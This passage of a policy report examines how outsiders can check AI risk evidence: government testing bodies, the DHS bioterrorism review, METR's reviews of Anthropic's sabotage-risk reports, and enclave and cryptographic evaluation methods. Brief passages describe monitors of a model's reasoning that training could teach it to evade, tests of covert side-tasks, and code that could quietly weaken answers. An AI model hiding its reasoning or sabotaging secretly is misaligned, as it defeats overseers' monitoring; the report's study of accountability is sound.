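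CAISI could publish a simple tally, without naming any model, of how often its rating differed from the developer's and how often a developer changed something as a result. If the two ratings never differed in more than 40 evaluations, the developers' estimates might be very good, or the government might be relying on them too heavily. Outsiders would learn far more about the value of the testing from a few disagreements, with a note of who turned out to be right, than from the number of evaluations.

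Instead the centre has become less open. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. Two anonymous former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention. Outsiders can't tell whether the critics are right, because they have no recent findings to examine.

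Some of the centre's work with partners is still published. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions and that the best of the about 30 models Scale AI tested answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale AI's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but the reported scores are for models alone, so they don't measure this. Scale AI also keeps the questions private.

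### A secret test with a secret pass mark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) controls this designation. The order forbids interpreting it as creating a compulsory licence. Companies that take part agree to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

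The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures or the date companies would start using them. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that talks on the next steps were under way. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the government still had not released the framework.

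Secrecy keeps the test questions out of training data and avoids publishing a list of what the NSA considers dangerous, which could help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from detecting a bad question, a scoring error or a badly chosen threshold. If a model isn't designated, the public can't tell whether it fell far below the threshold, just missed it or was never tested.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. The federation proposes an assessor from a government-funded defence research centre, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

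An assessor of this kind could catch technical mistakes, and the US National Academies' review of a classified risk assessment is a precedent. But the centres' existing work for the same agencies, which the federation counts as an advantage, is also a weakness. A centre that relies on Department of Defense contracts is independent of OpenAI but much less independent of the officials whose benchmark it would be judging.

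The NSA could also offer some evidence about the benchmark without revealing the questions, by running it on several open-weight models and publishing the scores. Outsiders could then check whether it ranks those models in roughly the same order as public tests do. A close match would suggest that the benchmark measures something similar to what those tests measure. If the rankings differed substantially, a cleared assessor would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

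### The British institute publishes

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It released its findings six days later, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and security experts cited them widely.

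Wide citation mostly indicates that people wanted a second opinion. It doesn't make the findings correct, and few of the people who cited them could have repeated the tests. But publication lets outsiders compare the institute's results with Anthropic's own account of the model, and other testers can report later if they get different results. Because the institute published within days, people could also use the findings while the model was still current. Laboratory trials have not produced findings in time for that.

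Money is part of the explanation. News Times reports that the British government has backed the institute with £360 million, compared with about $10 million for its American counterpart in 2026. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the two are not directly comparable. Associated Press puts the American annual budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

The institute also has ties to politicians. The Star reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. The government has ties to the companies too. DSIT (2025), the department responsible for technology, announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release that gave the institute its present name. Like CAISI, the institute can test unreleased models only if developers let it, so a company that disliked a published result could refuse access to its next model.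 The institute's published record makes such pressure easier to notice, because readers could see a sudden gap or a change of tone.

### A biosecurity lab with company support

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. The government describes the lab as the first organisation in the world dedicated to AI biosecurity (*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, whose members the government has not yet named.

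The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. They don't include testing AI models. Hindustan Times describes one of its two main objectives as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but this goes beyond the government's list of first tasks. Testing remains the job of the AI Security Institute, which will receive another £120 million according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. (His article prints euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.)

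If the companies deliver everything they have promised, they will provide two-thirds of the announced total, mostly in forms other than money. OpenAI is offering computing power, credits for using its models, and access to the most capable relevant ones. Anthropic is offering credits, access and technical support. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only with the company that issued them.

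For developing vaccines, this is mainly a commercial problem. The lab might choose Claude or GPT because it's free, even if another tool would work better, and then find it hard to switch. The government has also arranged research partnerships with Google DeepMind and the British firm Basecamp Research, which should reduce that risk a little.

The conflict would be more serious if anyone asked the lab to judge how dangerous the companies' models are, because these companies supply most of its resources. After an unwelcome finding, the lab could lose the tools it needs for the rest of its work. People also move between the two sides. Reid quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. That isn't evidence of improper influence, but it is a reason to put the terms of the support in writing. The companies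 could commit their credits for a fixed number of years, whatever the lab publishes, and give up any right to approve its findings.

These terms would matter even if the lab never formally tests a model. Its experienced scientists will use some of the most capable models on real biological problems. If the lab recorded how long matched tasks took with and without AI, this entirely beneficial work could help provide evidence that uplift trials with novices can't. A large speed-up would help the companies sell their models to drug developers, but it would also suggest that the same models could help a skilled attacker.

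## Outside review of unpublished evidence

Companies and governments can also show unpublished evidence to outside reviewers, who then publish a judgement of it. Journals do something similar when they send a paper to referees, but a journal's readers can study the paper and decide whether the referees missed something. When the evidence stays secret, readers have only the reviewers' conclusion and whatever reasons the reviewers can give.

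An outside review can establish that competent people read the evidence and thought it supported the conclusion, and that the passages missing from the public version contain what their labels describe. It can't show that the underlying measurements are right unless the reviewers repeat some of them, and few other people can catch the reviewers' mistakes.

A lot depends on the terms of the review. The organisation under review may choose and pay the reviewers, or leave the choice to someone else. It may show them raw results or only a draft report, and may or may not let them run tests. Someone also has to decide what to cut before publication and whether reviewers can disagree publicly.

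### A secret assessment of bioterrorism

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a secret document that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The analysts combined probabilities supplied by dozens of specialists with computer models of an attack's effects. DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. According to the council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements*, DHS paid for the review under a contract.

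In its interim report, the review committee called the method "adequate but incomplete". In its final report, it concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee said its view changed because it had not seen the assessment when it wrote the interim report. The National Academies confirm that the interim findings were based solely on briefings.

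DHS (2008) disputed this in a technical reply to a draft of the final report. Its security records showed that it had sent copies of the assessment to the committee's chair, another member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006, at least three months before the interim report came out. Both accounts could be true if the rest of the committee hadn't received a copy, or if the interim report was already nearly finished. If the committee's explanation is right, briefings by the organisation under review made the work look better than it was. DHS answered that the committee had known about most of the supposed flaws since the first briefings.

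### What the committee found, and what DHS replied

Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), summarised their criticisms for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They objected most strongly to how DHS had modelled terrorists. Specialists had assigned fixed probabilities to each choice an attacker might make, such as which target to attack, as an engineer would to the failure of a pump. But attackers can see defences and change their plans.

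Estimates of AI risk can go wrong if they treat the probability of each attack as fixed, because someone who finds one company's model well guarded can try another company's. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to strike either of two cities, and an attack on either would kill 1,000 people. A new defence in the first city would cut the deaths there to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected number of deaths per attack falls from 1,000 to 550. If the attacker notices the defence and chooses the other city, the number stays at 1,000.

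Parnell and colleagues also argued from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They wrote that specialists would have given that exact plot a tiny probability, so the calculated risk would have looked insignificant. This argument is less convincing, because any exact plot is unlikely in advance and a risk assessment is supposed to add up the risks of many plots.

DHS had answers to all the main criticisms, and outsiders can check some of them.

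| The committee's criticism | The reply from DHS | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment treats terrorists' choices as random events | Intelligence analysts considered terrorists' aims when they gave the probabilities | The argument about method, but not how the analysts reasoned |
| It shows each agent's risk only as a share of the total | Senior officials wanted relative risks, and restoring the absolute figures would be easy | What the shares can and can't reveal |
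| Its model of how disease spreads needs data that nobody has | The committee reviewed a model proposed for 2008, and the 2006 version used that type for only six of the 28 agents | The dates and slides of the briefings, but not the 2006 model |
| Mathematical mistakes corrupted the results | One equation was wrong, and it had no effect on the relative risks | Whether that one error would cancel out, but not whether there were others |

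Each side had a point on the first criticism. DHS needed some way to allow for attackers changing their plans, at least when comparing defences. But the committee's preferred models assumed that terrorists would know which choices would do the most damage, and DHS replied that even the government's experts couldn't always predict that. DHS also asked two risk analysts to poll others in the field, and later published their May 2008 letter to the Academies' president. Most of this dispute was about method, so outsiders could follow it without a security clearance.

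The incorrect equation was for the expected number of attacks before the authorities stopped the attackers. DHS said that the error scaled every agent's risk equally, so it cancelled out when DHS divided each risk by the total. The arithmetic is sound, but publishing only shares hides the size of the total risk. If the total were ten times as high, the published figures would be the same, so a reader couldn't tell whether the country was spending too little or too much on defence.

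The most serious accusation against the committee concerns the disease model. DHS said that key sentences in the draft closely matched an email from a guest who had arrived late to one presentation, on plans for the next assessment, and who said he had had an hour's exposure to the work. DHS printed passages from the email beside the committee's text, and the resemblance is easy to see. Parnell and colleagues nevertheless repeated the criticism of the model in their article, saying that no agent on the list had enough data to support such a detailed model.

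The Academies had the committee's report peer reviewed before publication, but this offered little protection against such mistakes because, as DHS pointed out, the peer reviewers could not read the classified assessment. They could judge whether the committee's criticisms followed from its description of the assessment, but not whether the description was accurate.

### What happened to the recommendations

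Parnell and colleagues asked DHS to appoint an independent panel of senior experts, to involve the people who would use the assessment, and to adopt models in which attackers respond to defences. DHS said it had already planned work on such models for 2009 and had added wider economic losses to its 2008 assessment, but it refused to stop using the 2006 assessment. DHS (2008) publicly promised to follow all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left DHS to decide which ones qualified.

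The publication of the dispute was much better than the promise. On one web page, DHS posted the committee's 272-page report, a letter of objection, its 23-page technical reply and 287 pages of supporting material. Readers without access to the assessment could see where the two sides disagreed and notice when one side failed to answer the other. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) still includes the charge that mistakes corrupted the results, so DHS's reply evidently didn't persuade the committee to withdraw it.

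The review was also slow. DHS commissioned it in 2006 and received it in September 2008. The committee finished its deliberations without seeing the 2008 assessment, though its members thought the changes would not have altered their verdict. AI companies release new models every few months, so a two-year review of one model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

### METR's access to Anthropic's reports

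The most detailed published reviews of an AI company's unpublished evidence are METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. This is a different danger from weapons, and the first report explicitly excluded the risk of helping novices make biological weapons. The reviews still show how a company can give outsiders access to confidential evidence.

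For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted version it planned to publish. It asked METR to assess how much it had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden information about how far its newer models differed from older ones. Anthropic added a summary.

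METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, describes five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR mostly agreed, but thought one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted material had much influence on METR's conclusions.

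This is useful reassurance about the passages that Anthropic marked as missing, but it doesn't cover facts that never appeared in the report. METR learned several of those facts by asking questions, and it didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included them.

In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including one about the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which training could teach the model to hide. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Checking only the redactions would not have uncovered this problem.

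METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic allowed this, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models. It ran its own tests of Anthropic's models for other purposes, but mostly had to accept the company's account of its own experiments.

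### Objections that disappear in private

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR marked some objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why the model was more willing to help with AI safety research, and it dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers know that METR accepted the explanation, but they can't evaluate it themselves.

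METR listed every objection it removed after Anthropic revised the report, including two it had rated as significant. It also disclosed that, according to Anthropic, a test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a second task had methodological problems, and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

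METR made one of its best findings without special access. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR noticed in the public system card that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them.

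METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The review took about three weeks and finished after the model's release, so it couldn't have influenced that decision.

METR later published a dissent, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which found that Anthropic's argument about models automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR released both its original review and the updated one, which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. It promised another review if the final wording was materially different.

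### Advice that OpenAI accepted and refused

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst an attacker could do by modifying it. Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, commented on the method.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added a test whose questions couldn't have been in the model's training data. It refused to drop an older test whose questions might have been, partly because there were few tests of that kind.

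Publishing the refusals is good practice and takes little effort. Readers can judge whether the reasons are convincing, and the reviewers can object in public if OpenAI has described their advice unfairly. The figures don't show how much each change affected the risk estimate, though, and one refused recommendation could matter more than 11 accepted ones. OpenAI could have shown the effect of each important change by giving its estimate before and after.

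### Reviewing chemical and biological evidence

Outside review of claims about weapons has been patchier. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1 used only public evidence. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. But they noted that the decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed how much the model helped with chemical weapons.

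The reviewers also suspected that one biological design test had underestimated the model. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, which would cost $300 to $750 at the rates the reviewers estimated Anthropic paid for such work. The model could use a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), which the reviewers priced at about $50. By those figures, the budget for each human was six to 15 times the model's, although the reviewers estimated an overall gap of two to ten times. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changed when the model had more computing time. Someone with access to the model could settle the question by rerunning the test with a higher limit.

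For some other risks, such as models acting on their own, Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version. MCNAIR found no sign that it had done so for chemical and biological risks. The reviewers suggested repeating an arrangement that SecureBio had described in its report on a recent Anthropic risk report. Under that arrangement, an assessor sees all the unpublished data behind a decision and can ask follow-up questions.

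Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans to have at least one expert, candid and "disinterested" outside party review its risk reports once models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. More generally, it only "aims" for outside review, and its summary of plans for chemical and biological risks doesn't mention any. The gap is odd because outsiders can test a model's research skills fairly freely but can't easily test its ability to help with weapons.

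### Paid, cleared and under contract

Critics of confidential review worry that reviewers who need an organisation's money or permission will avoid offending it. Defenders usually reply that nobody else can see the evidence, so a compromised reviewer is better than none.

The record supports the critics less than they might expect. DHS paid for a review that recommended that it stop using its own assessment. METR depends on companies for access to unreleased evidence, but it published a clear disagreement with Anthropic. Reviewers may also be biased for reasons other than money. DHS complained that the chair of the Academies' committee had been promoting his own model at conferences as the best way to analyse bioterrorism, and that the committee then recommended it.

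But these are only the reviews that reached the public. Anthropic could remove sensitive details from the Opus 4.6 review or veto its publication. Suppose half of all such reviews are unfavourable and companies block four-fifths of those. Out of 100 reviews, the public would see 50 favourable and 10 unfavourable, so 83% of published reviews would be favourable even if every reviewer was honest.

Anthropic reduced the risk of a review being suppressed unnoticed by letting METR say publicly that one was under way. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. Anthropic checked the review before publication, and the only resulting change, which METR disclosed, was to reword one minor point so that it revealed less about how the company had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact information but not to give them a general veto over publication.

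METR accepted weaker terms in a pilot with several companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove such information, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. These terms may have persuaded more companies to take part, but readers can't know whether a company with worse results withdrew.

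Outsiders can see some of the evidence. METR found the problem with the employee survey in a public document, and MCNAIR raised its doubts about the biological test without any special access. Companies could publish more of what reviewers ask for, as Anthropic did after METR's request in 2025, and regulators could see some of the rest. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish a summary of most risks and give regulators a confidential annex on threats from company staff.

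When evidence has to stay secret, it would help if the people under review did not choose the reviewers. Anthropic took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be financially independent of the company, the power to request reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A second reviewer with the same access would also help, especially if both wrote down their conclusions before comparing them. Two reviewers who need the same company's goodwill could still make the same mistake, but if they disagreed, readers would at least know which conclusions were uncertain.

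### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes external auditors, who would visit to check a company's controls rather than work there as the evaluators would.

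An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a reviewer of finished reports might not know to ask about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month lapse in those filters, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. A reviewer might read a correct description of the filters without learning that they were off for some users, but someone with access to the live systems could check.

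Working inside a company further weakens evaluators' independence. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may come to see problems as the staff do, and the company can make their work difficult without formally refusing them anything. The pledges will therefore mean little until the companies say who appoints the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish without permission. Evaluators should at least be able to announce that the company has denied a request, even if the subject has to stay secret.

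The evaluators' attention needs checking as well. METR recommended that Anthropic test its internal review processes by trying to get problems past them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust or a regulator could test the embedded evaluators the same way, with planted errors like those in SaferAI's experiment, and publish how many the evaluators caught.

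## Hardware and cryptographic checks on hidden tests

Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators see a company's secrets only if the company decides to trust them. An evaluator can also have secrets to protect, because its held-out test questions could leak when it sends them to the company's servers. If the company instead gives the evaluator its model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, it risks losing its most valuable property.

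The two sides can give everything to a host they both trust. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes such a service, which NIST announced in July 2026. The agency tests models on data their developers never see. The two sides can also avoid using real secrets, as Anthropic and NNSA did with artificial prompts for the nuclear classifier. A third option is to use special hardware and cryptography, which replace some of the trust in people with checks that either side can carry out.

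### Inside a secure enclave

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so not even the computer's owner can read it.

Enclaves depend on *hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash, that identifies the file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

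Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for testing a secret model with secret questions:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. Each can give the other a fake version of its material, so that both can write code that will work with the real thing.
2. One of them rents a machine from a cloud company and starts an enclave on it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
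3. The enclave computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. The processor signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Producing this signed report for someone elsewhere to check is called *remote attestation*.
4. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. The report must also contain a random number that they have just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
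5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and its own code. Both encrypt their files so that only this enclave can read them.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the test only when both have approved it.
7. The enclave releases the agreed output to whichever party the two have chosen, then shuts down. The key to its memory is destroyed.

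The sixth step is difficult when the code is also secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, and software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, and can't send anything out. This protects the questions but doesn't show that the hidden code leaves the model's answers unchanged, because someone could use approved operations to build a filter that detects dangerous questions and weakens the answers.

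The protection an enclave gives also depends on what it outputs. A single score reveals little about the model or the questions, but an evaluator often needs the full answers to mark them. A helpful-only model's answers to questions about weapons could be the most dangerous material in the evaluation, and the enclave no longer protects them once it has released them.

### Rehearsals with public models

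OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried the approach in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that neither side put a real secret at risk. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

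Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Preparation and approval took about 96% of that time, and moving the files, running the model and returning the result took the other 71 seconds. The researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) described a fuller system, which they built at the University of Cambridge. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclaves they rented from Amazon couldn't use graphics processors, the chips that normally run AI models, so they ran the model on ordinary processors. They also compressed its weights to fit the available memory.

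| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. But the second ratio compares ordinary processors without an enclave ($2.61) to the graphics processor ($0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

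Most of that penalty came from the slow processors, and newer hardware can avoid it. The OpenMined pilot had already used a graphics processor with a built-in enclave. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims that the company's current chips run models at up to 98% of normal speed with the protection on, and that up to eight chips can work together. That is the manufacturer's best case, but a much larger slowdown would still be acceptable for a test of a few thousand questions.

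### A proprietary model and unseen questions

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tested one of its proprietary models this way: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. MLCommons, an organisation that develops benchmarks, supplied one set of questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime and had never been processed by any model. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, encrypted these questions and marked the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied a second set, about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

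OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators never saw the weights and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers. Unlike the 2024 pilot, this evaluation protected material that both sides wanted to keep secret.

However, the pilot offered weaker protection than enclaves are designed to provide. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report, so in principle Google could have issued a false report without the manufacturer's help.

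In their report on the Gemini tests, Trask and colleagues acknowledge two more gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get an identical hash, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. They therefore have to rely on others for assurance that the enclave ran the source code they can read.

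The pilot still offers good protection against accidents, such as a server log that ends up in training data. Such accidents are common enough to matter, since Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. But the evaluator still relied on Google's honesty for protection against deliberate cheating. Renting the enclave from a different cloud company and having someone else verify the attestation would reduce that reliance.

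Trask and colleagues show that the procedure can work, but they don't give the model's scores, so their report adds nothing to what is known about Gemini's dangers.

The next difficulty is model size, since the pilot used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors for the weights alone, and all the connections between the processors would need protection. Trask and colleagues consider the human work a bigger obstacle than computing, because legal agreements and code review take most of the effort. NIST is also working with OpenMined's software and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

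Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly useful for sensitive tests by government bodies. But encryption doesn't change who may legally hold classified information, so a government would still have to authorise a company's data centre to receive classified questions. It might refuse however secure the enclave was.

### If the hardware is broken

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by exploiting patterns in encrypted memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws. An attestation report shows which version a machine is running, so a careful user can refuse a machine running an old one, but the report won't reveal flaws that nobody has disclosed.

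Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes the result harder to forge but makes the model weights and test questions easier to steal. Suppose three kinds of enclave each have an independent 5% chance of having a flaw that an attacker can use. An attacker would have to break all three to forge the result, which has a probability of about one in 8,000 (0.05³). Stealing the weights or the questions requires breaking only one, and the chance of that rises from 5% with one enclave to 14% with three (1 − 0.95³). A regulator worried about fraud might therefore want three enclaves even though a company worried about theft would probably choose one.

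### Proving a score without showing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used short zero-knowledge proofs to let a developer prove that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on public inputs.

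The developer first publishes a hash or similar fingerprint of the weights. It then runs the test and expresses the whole calculation as equations that hold only if every step was correct. It uses these equations to produce a proof that anyone can check without seeing the weights.

Checking can be fast because these systems convert the equations into polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. Suppose the polynomials have degree one billion, and the check compares them at one point chosen at random from 10³⁸ possibilities. If the developer has made even one false step, the two sides of an equation will differ at almost every point, and the chance that the check misses the error is at most 10⁹ ÷ 10³⁸, or one in 10²⁹.

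Most of the computing goes into producing the proof. To write one token, a model with eight billion weights performs roughly eight billion multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described the method as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. They gave no exact figure, but a thousandfold slowdown would turn a one-hour test into about six weeks of computing.

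The method also has the limitation that it hides the weights from the evaluator but not the questions from the developer. Only the developer has the weights, so it has to run the questions through the model to produce the proof. If the evaluator revealed the questions only after the developer had published the model's fingerprint, the developer couldn't train that model on them without changing the fingerprint. But it could train its next model on them, so the evaluator would need new questions for each test. Specialists take a long time to write good questions about weapons, so an enclave is the better choice for most hidden tests.

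### Fixing a finding now and revealing it later

A tester who can't safely publish a finding yet can use a *hash commitment* to prove later what it was. Making one takes almost no effort.

Suppose a tester finishes an uplift trial in March. Of 80 people using the model, 12 completed the harmful task, and the developer needs six months to improve its safeguards before the result is made public. The tester writes "12 of 80 succeeded with the model", adds a long random string, and publishes the hash of the two together. In September, the tester publishes the sentence and the string. Anyone can hash them and compare that hash with the one from March. If the tester had changed the 12 to an 8, the hashes wouldn't match.

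The random string keeps readers from guessing the result. Without it, a reader who guessed the wording could hash a sentence for each of the 81 possible results, from 0 to 80, and find the match. With a random 128-bit string, the reader would have up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings to try for each sentence.

A dishonest tester could publish 81 hashes, one for each possible result, and later reveal only the convenient one. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments a tester has made and what became of each.

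Anthropic has used cryptographic commitments on a large scale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described the model as strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic couldn't publish most of its evidence because more than 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company instead published commitments to the undisclosed details and promised to release those details once patches were in place, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

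Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of such commitments, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw when the period it allows for private repair ends, and has done so for flaws in widely used software, including OpenSSL, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. To confirm that Anthropic has opened a particular hash from April, a reader would need the exact text it hashed, not just the project's name and the type of flaw.

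If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, its hash stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn, which helps guard against selective disclosure. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. A reader who wants proof of timing needs a copy of the page that someone else saved.

A hash also can't show that a flaw is real. Anthropic reported 5,087 findings to the people who maintain the software, and no outside security firm had checked 3,225 of them (63%). Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed as valid. They gave the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of the cases compared, but agreed with only 56% of its "critical" ratings. These reviews are much better evidence of the model's ability than the 7,349 hashes.

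Commitments would be just as useful for the uplift trials. Gupta and colleagues could have published a hash of their analysis plan before the Amazon trial and revealed the plan afterwards, with any sensitive scenarios in a separately hashed file for an auditor. The hash would not have disclosed the plan, and readers could have checked for themselves that the company had set its criteria in advance.

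### A genuine result on the wrong model

If every signature is valid and every hash matches, the evaluator knows that a particular program put particular questions to a particular set of weights and produced a particular score. This verifies the score but not the test's construct validity, because an enclave would certify the score even if the test measured the wrong thing. The MLCommons questions tested how a model responds to hazardous requests, not how much it would help someone carry out an attack.

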